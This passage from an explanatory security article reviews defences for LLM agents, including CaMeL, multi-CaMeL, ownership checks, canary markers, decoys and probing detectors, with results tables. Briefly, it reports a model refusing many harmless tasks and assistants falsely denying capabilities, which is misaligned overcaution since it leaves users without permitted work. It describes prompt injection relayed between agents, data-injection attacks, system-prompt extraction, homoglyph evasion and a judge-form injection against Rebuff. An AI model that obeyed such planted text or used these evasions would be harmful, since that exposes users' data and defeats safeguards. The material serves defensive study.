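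5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

Text planted in the email can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it can still supply a false address. The policy check then has to detect that the recipient isn't allowed to read the notes.

#### Security against task completion

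*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* shows how much depends on the labels and policies. Its attacks disguise planted text as data that the agent trusts, such as the sender of an email, and contain no instructions for the agent. The study ran 108 of these attacks and 96 ordinary tasks on GPT-5.2.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
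| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks each call against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Separating the two models without any policies left CaMeL open to 25.0% of the attacks. Adding its normal tracking reduced this only to 23.1%, because a bug removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. Only the strict version, which also tracks how data affects which steps the program takes, stopped every attack. But with it, the agent failed more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, which few companies would accept for a general assistant.

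#### Several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each one uses it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled this instruction as data, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary containing it into a message to a notification agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted text as an instruction and sent the email.

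Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels travel with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits the work among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. These are the results for four of their five models:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
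|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

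Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion as modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5's rate fell by about 21 percentage points. Its security did not measurably improve, because none of the attacks had worked on it without multi-CaMeL. They rightly warn that stronger attacks might work. The case for using multi-CaMeL with current models therefore rests more on its guarantee than on these scores. The weaker models gained far more protection but completed about two-thirds fewer tasks.

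Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in that program, so it can't change course as an ordinary agent can when a search returns something unexpected. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output in advance so the program can read it.

Even when a plan is sound, whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so repeated retries can reveal something about that data. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss another group's criticism that the original CaMeL retries after a failure, and their own version doesn't retry.

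CaMeL by itself also doesn't restrict an over-privileged account. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if a customer asks for a stranger's order, the program will look it up. A policy could block the lookup, but only if someone had written the same ownership rule that an ordinary tool needs.

### What MCP and OWASP ask for

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorization optional (*Authorization*, 2026). Servers that support it over the web "should" follow its authorization rules, which build on OAuth. The July revision requires clients to specify which server a token is for, so that one server can't use it at another. Tabata points out that authorization in an MCP deployment may span several systems, services and organisations (*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026).

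In OAuth, a token's permissions are called scopes. A draft on the Model Context Protocol site recommends that servers advertise only the scopes needed for basic functions. Clients can then request more when an operation needs them. If the server doesn't specify which scopes to use, the client requests every advertised scope, so a server that advertises all its scopes gives clients broad access from the start.

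The developer still has to add a check for who owns each record. A scope such as "read orders" doesn't specify whose orders, so a server could follow the authorization rules and still return order 5521 to the wrong customer.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list, which is advisory, ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the software vendor Superblocks, lists recommended measures that include giving tools only the access they need, requiring human approval for consequential actions, and strictly limiting access to anything the model can retrieve. These measures match the designs described here, except that neither summary mentions uniform denials.

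### The shop assistant, redesigned

The shop has one agent, three tools and no delegation. For a deployment this simple, *Authorization Architectures* treats verified identity and enforcement on every call as essential, and logs as important. Narrowing authority between agents can wait until the shop adds a second one.

| Part | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Returns any order, using the shared account | Returns an order only if it belongs to the signed-in customer |
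| Refund | The model supplies the amount | The code calculates the amount from the order, and the customer confirms it with a button outside the chat |
| Tools offered | All three, always | Refunds only when the customer has an order that qualifies |
| System prompt | The assistant's job, tone and refund rules | The same, but the code enforces the rules |
| Refused lookup | Varies by tool | "No such order in this account" |
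| Log | Shows only the service account | Shows the customer, the call and the reason for any refusal |

The policy documents are open to every customer, so they need no filter. If the shop later wrote confidential guidance for staff, it should keep that guidance in a separate index. CaMeL would add little, because the assistant reads almost no outside text except the customer's own messages. It would add more if the assistant began to read product reviews or messages from sellers.

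When a customer now asks about order 5521, the model may request the lookup exactly as before, but it receives only the standard refusal. These are the results to expect from the same probing:

| Probe | Original assistant | Redesigned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what it can do | Describes orders, refunds and policies | Much the same |
| Ask about a stranger's order | Reveals the name and address | No such order in this account |
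| Ask about an order that doesn't exist | Not found | No such order in this account |
| Request a large refund on a stranger's order | The error confirms that the order exists and limits its price | No such order in this account |
| Forge a message in which the shop approves the lookup | Reveals the name and address if the model accepts it | No such order in this account |
| Extract the system prompt | Reveals the refund rules, which only the model enforces | Reveals the rules, but they still apply |
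| Ask 200 questions about shop policies | Reveals most of the documents | The same |

The forged message may still fool the model, but the model no longer makes the decision. The shop can test this with two customer accounts and should repeat the test for every tool, because a check in the order lookup doesn't protect the refund tool.

The redesign takes the shop some development time and adds a click to each refund for customers. Customers who ordered as guests or under an old email address will have to contact a person, because the assistant can't find those orders.

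An attacker can still learn a few things from an ordinary account. A customer can work out the refund rules by requesting refunds on real purchases. Anyone who steals a customer's password can see everything that customer can see. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, a customer can place two orders a week apart and compare their numbers to estimate how many orders the shop received that week. Random order numbers would prevent this estimate.

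## Should capabilities be hidden, and can probing be detected?

The redesigned shop assistant still describes its features to anyone who asks. Security specialists disagree about whether an application should do this and whether its owner should treat such questions as the start of an attack.

### Two views of a harmless question

Akamai argues that an attacker can combine individually harmless answers into a plan. An attacker who learns that an assistant searches a knowledge base can ask where its documents come from. If they include support tickets, the attacker has found a place to plant text. Akamai therefore wants companies to watch for such questions, though it concedes that some could be reasonable requests for transparency.

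OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even if the prompt's exact text never leaks, an attacker can work out many of its rules by using the application and observing the results. If a leaked list of user roles lets somebody change records, the underlying fault is that the application left authorization to the model. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition applies the same advice to all hidden context.

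The threat model for OpenClaw applies the same reasoning to tools. It rates the risk from an attacker listing them as low because OpenClaw generally documents its tools anyway. It lists no specific mitigation but suggests that developers consider controlling which tools are visible. By contrast, Giskard's *Internal Information Exposure*, the documentation for a security scanner, describes a probe that tries to list an agent's tools, because the list helps an attacker. Both positions can be reasonable, since OpenClaw's tools are generally documented in public and a bank's internal tools may not be.

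Both sides cite OWASP's 2026 list. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes for Akamai that the new entry on hidden context formalises the risk the company had identified. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, gives this some support. It reports that OWASP describes exposure as an amplifier that makes other attacks more precise, with severity ranging from informational to critical. But OWASP advises designing as if the attacker already had the information. Meiri also writes that the entry has gained prominence, but it fell from seventh place to eighth as its scope grew.

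Neither side thinks that hiding things can replace permission checks. They differ over how much secrecy and monitoring are worth once those checks exist.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher should cause no trouble if its design fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is much easier to change after a leak than a design is, and fewer people know it.

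In an LLM application, the keys are the passwords, login tokens and service credentials. The design includes the system prompt, the tools and the rules for using them. The redesigned shop assistant passes this test for order lookups, because an attacker with a full copy of its code still needs another customer's login to read that customer's orders. The original assistant fails because its protection depended on nobody finding a request that the model would accept.

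The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design. A company can keep its tool schemas private as an extra obstacle, as long as nothing important depends on their secrecy. The obstacle may be small, since hiding the descriptions of an application's other tools did little to stop ToolSiphon.

It is also a poor fit for some parts of an LLM application. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because they expect it to survive close study, but developers can't expect that of a model's resistance to prompt injection. An attacker who knows the exact separators or wording in a prompt may find a successful attack sooner. Secrecy can delay an attacker, but the developer can't know for how long.

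Sometimes a company wants to protect the prompt text itself. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, point out that people sell prompts, and argue that applications able to take sensitive actions, such as shopping for the user, still need protection against leaks. The first argument is sound within its scope, since a permission check on refunds doesn't stop a competitor from copying a prompt. The second is weaker, because the application should check that a purchase is authorized whether or not an attacker has read the prompt.

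### What users need to know

Customers have their own reasons to ask what an assistant can do. They may need to know who can read the conversation before deciding whether to share a medical detail, or whether the assistant can issue a refund or only explain the policy.

Tool descriptions can also serve as a manual. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison calls them arguably more important than the system prompt for people who want to make full use of Claude. He asked Claude for its tools and got a list of 23, including tools for searching the web and the user's past conversations. The published prompt for Opus 4.7 also includes an instruction to search for a suitable tool before telling a user that the model lacks access to something. This should reduce false denials, which mislead ordinary users at least as much as attackers.

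Instructions to guard the system prompt can make an assistant worse at its job. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that they make a model evasive and lead it to refuse harmless questions, without stopping a determined attacker. The argument is from experience, so the size of the effect is unclear. For example, the shop's assistant could refuse to summarise its refund rules for a customer because they are part of the system prompt.

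A developer can usually tell customers what they need to know without publishing everything. A help page can list the actions the assistant can take, the data it can read and how long the company keeps conversations, but leave out parameter names and separators. The page is also more reliable than the model's description of itself, if somebody keeps it up to date.

### Who publishes system prompts

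Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* says it was the first AI provider to do this, and did so for transparency. The article also gives the usual objection that a malicious user who can read a prompt may find a way around it.

xAI followed after an incident. On May 14, 2025, somebody made what the company called an unauthorized change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which began to produce replies about "white genocide". The Decoder reported that xAI then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, along with stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. A statement quoted by Willison in July 2025 gives a broader reason, that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

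According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI had published the system prompts for their main assistants by November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab that published system prompts for its chat products. Either xAI had stopped by then or Willison wasn't counting its GitHub page.

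OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people see the important rules behind its models' behavior and the reasons for them, mainly through that document. It also promises further transparency when OpenAI changes behavior significantly by other means, including system messages. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, published by the University of California, San Francisco, not OpenAI, attributes the secrecy of the actual instructions partly to concerns about security and misuse.

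Published prompts can also be incomplete or out of date. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers the Claude website and mobile apps, and its updates don't apply to the API. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. He also asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to separate text blocks that the app adds for each feature. A line that xAI blamed for antisemitic replies in July 2025 never appeared in its published prompt history, apparently because staff updated the page by hand.

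These companies publish prompts for general assistants used by millions of people, and the public has an interest in what those assistants may discuss. A shop has less reason to publish its own prompt. Still, Anthropic and xAI show that a company can publish much of a prompt and keep running the product, which would be hard if the application depended on the prompt's secrecy.

### Ways to notice probing

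A marker string, often called a canary word, is a random sequence of characters that the developer puts in the system prompt. The application searches every reply for it. If the marker appears, the prompt has probably leaked, and the application can withhold the reply. Using a different marker for each conversation also lets the developer trace a leaked copy to the conversation it came from. Markers often survive translation, as the planted code in NEVAN did, but an attacker can evade the check by asking for a summary or an encoded version of the prompt.

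Decoys work on a similar principle. The shop could create an order that belongs to nobody, give it a number that customers are unlikely to type by accident, and record every attempt to open it. The lookup should return the standard refusal so the attacker doesn't recognize the decoy. The shop could also put a false service key in the prompt. The key grants no access, but any attempt to use it shows that somebody has read the prompt.

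A decoy tool is less appealing than a decoy record, which rarely deceives anyone who isn't looking for it. The shop could list a function that appears to export every customer's details but only raises an alarm. However, the model might call it during ordinary work, or tell an honest customer that the shop has such a function.

Query limits slow an attacker down. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* recommends them because they give the owner time to notice an attempt. In the earlier example of comparing refusal rates, an attacker needed 118 conversations to check for one tool. A limit of 20 new conversations a day would stretch that to six days, and few customers would reach that limit. The limit has to apply per account, not per conversation, because each trial starts a new conversation. An attacker with many accounts can still get around it.

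The last method scores a whole conversation. Asking what an assistant can do is normal, but a customer who then asks about its limits, the exact parameters of its tools and another customer's order looks more suspicious, even if each message is polite. A monitor can combine this evidence with Bayes' rule, as an attacker can with an assistant's replies. Each message's likelihood ratio is how many times more often attackers send that kind of message than ordinary users do. Suppose one session in 1,000 is probing, and the four messages have ratios of 1.5, 4, 10 and 5 (all invented). The ratios multiply to 300, so the odds of probing rise from 1/999 to 300/999, a probability of about 23%. Any one of these messages alone would have left the probability below 1%.

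Related messages should count for less, as in the attacker's calculation, because a curious programmer who asks about one tool parameter will probably ask about several. Attackers can also spread their questions over several sessions. To detect this, the company has to link conversations and keep them for longer, which reduces its customers' privacy.

### What a test of three detectors found

In June 2025, Gakh and Bahsi compared three open-source detectors, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. They built an assistant on GPT-3.5-turbo that could list and read documents, then tried to extract its system prompt. Each attack used one or more of five techniques, which included plain requests, misspelled words and long runs of repeated characters. They kept 1,000 successful attacks in each of 11 classes and added 1,000 ordinary requests.

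The detectors combine a small model trained to classify injections, a comparison of each request with a store of known attacks, and a large language model that scores the request. Vigil and Rebuff also use marker strings.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with the researchers' improvements | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0.0% |
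| The researchers' own combination | 98.1% | 1.6% |

These figures are probably optimistic. Gakh and Bahsi chose some alarm thresholds using the same requests they then used to measure performance. Rebuff's score also includes their repairs to its marker check and error handling, so the standard version would have done worse.

#### Why the markers failed

As supplied, Vigil's marker check caught none of the attacks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of the attacks in any class. The model printed its instructions but left out the marker at the top. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the marker as part of the instructions, and that the symbols around Vigil's marker made it look like a code comment.

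They then added a sentence to the system prompt describing the marker as a secret that the model should reveal only when somebody asked for its instructions. With this change, Rebuff's check caught between 41% and 94% of each class, or 72% on average. Plain requests were the hardest to catch. A developer who uses markers should therefore test whether they appear in real leaks, since the model may have leaked the prompt without the marker when the check finds nothing.

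#### How an attacker can fool the other methods

Comparing inputs with known attacks works best on attacks that resemble the stored ones. Replacing letters with similar-looking characters cut Vigil's detection of plain requests from 85.9% to 55.9%. Adding disguised examples to Rebuff's store raised its detection of the same class from 71.8% to 99.7%.

Using a language model as a judge creates another target for injection. Rebuff inserts the user's request into a form that contains examples and asks a model to score it. Gakh and Bahsi added text that imitated the form's fields, so the model treated the real attack as one of the examples and scored a harmless phrase instead. This worked even with GPT-4o as the judge, and the same text also got the main model to reveal its instructions. Removing line breaks and field names from the request makes this attack harder.

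#### Newer models and newer tests

The same 11,000 attacks extracted the prompt about 2% of the time from GPT-4o and 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, so most of these attacks would probably fail today even without a detector. The study also included no plain questions like Akamai's.

Detectors for other kinds of attack had mixed results in 2026 tests. The role-spoofing detector by Edelman and colleagues did well against impersonation, but a model that judged ToolSiphon's questions one at a time couldn't stop the attack. That failure is a reason to score whole conversations instead, though it doesn't show how well such scoring would work. In August 2026 Meiri announced that Akamai would soon offer a detector for this sort of reconnaissance, but the announcement doesn't give the detection and false-alarm rates a buyer would need.

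### Why most alarms are false

Probing is presumably rare compared with ordinary use, and this matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 sessions is probing, and that a detector flags 90% of those sessions and 2% of the ordinary ones. These numbers are invented, but the detector would be a fairly good one. In 100,000 sessions:

- 100 are probing, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.
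- The detector raises 2,088 alarms, of which 90 are right.

Of the 2,088 alarms, 90 are correct. An alarm raises the probability that a customer is probing from 0.1% to 4.3%, but the customer is still very likely innocent.

In Gakh and Bahsi's test, 98.9% of LLM Guard's alarms were correct, but attacks outnumbered ordinary requests by 11 to 1. If 1 message in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection rates would make 0.8% of its alarms correct, compared with 2.8% for the improved Rebuff and 5.8% for the researchers' combination. Vigil raised no false alarms in 1,000 ordinary requests, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, 22% of its alarms would be correct.

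Those rates are for single messages, and a long conversation gives a detector more chances to be wrong. If it flags 2% of ordinary messages, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of innocent ten-message conversations at least once.

#### Blocking and logging

If the shop blocked every flagged session in the example, it would turn away about 22 ordinary customers for each prober. The prober could open another account and try again, and the block may have revealed which question triggered it. Logging the sessions instead avoids turning customers away, but somebody has to read the logs. At two minutes each, 2,088 alarms would take about 70 hours to review. If nobody has that time, the log will help only after an incident, when the shop wants to know what the attacker saw.

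A second check can help. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would catch 81% of probing sessions, and 67% of alarms would be correct. Two filters that look for the same words would make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. A decoy order is a better second check because it depends on what the customer tried to open, not on how they phrased the request.

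The case for blocking also depends on how common probing is. On a site where 1 session in 20 is probing, 70% of the sessions flagged by the detector from the example would be probing, and blocking them would be easier to defend.

The application can also take steps short of blocking a suspicious account, such as slowing it down, asking the customer to sign in again, or withdrawing the refund tool for that session. It can block a single reply without blocking the customer. Withholding a reply that contains the marker string does little harm, because an ordinary answer has no reason to include a random code.

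### It depends on what the attacker would learn

Hiding public features makes little sense. Customers need to know that the shop's assistant can look up orders, and the help page probably mentions it. An alarm on every question about such features would mostly flag people using the product as intended. Akamai's argument is stronger for details no customer needs, such as the name of an internal tool. SecureFlag's advice to show the model only the tools and parameters each task requires is sensible because it also limits what a successful attacker can do.

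It is harder to decide whether to hide internal rules. OWASP's 2025 entry gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt reveals a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and suggests that this would help attackers exceed it. Knowing the limit helps them do so only if the model enforces it, rather than the bank's own systems. But some rules are less effective once people know them. If the bank reviews payments above a secret threshold, a fraudster who learns the figure can stay just below it. The bank should keep that figure out of the model and watch for accounts that try a series of amounts to find it.

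Both positions lead to keeping credentials out of the prompt. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a working password to stay secret, and an attacker may be able to read the prompt. Monitoring is a poor substitute for removing the password, because the attacker may use it somewhere else before anybody sees the alert.

Even the existence of a private record can be sensitive, as when a clinic's assistant confirms that somebody is a patient. An assistant can be open about its features and still hide this by giving the same denial whether or not a record exists. Data from the current conversation needs separate treatment. OpenClaw rates extracting this data as a medium risk, higher than listing tools, because the agent needs access to the conversation to work. It keeps each sender's sessions apart and recommends removing sensitive details from the model's input.

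Monitoring also produces the strongest evidence of probing when the target is private records. Anyone might ask about orders, but a customer who requests 50 order numbers outside their own account is unlikely to have simply mistyped one. The shop can count those refused lookups in its tool log without judging the customer's wording, then pause lookups for that account and leave the rest of the assistant working.
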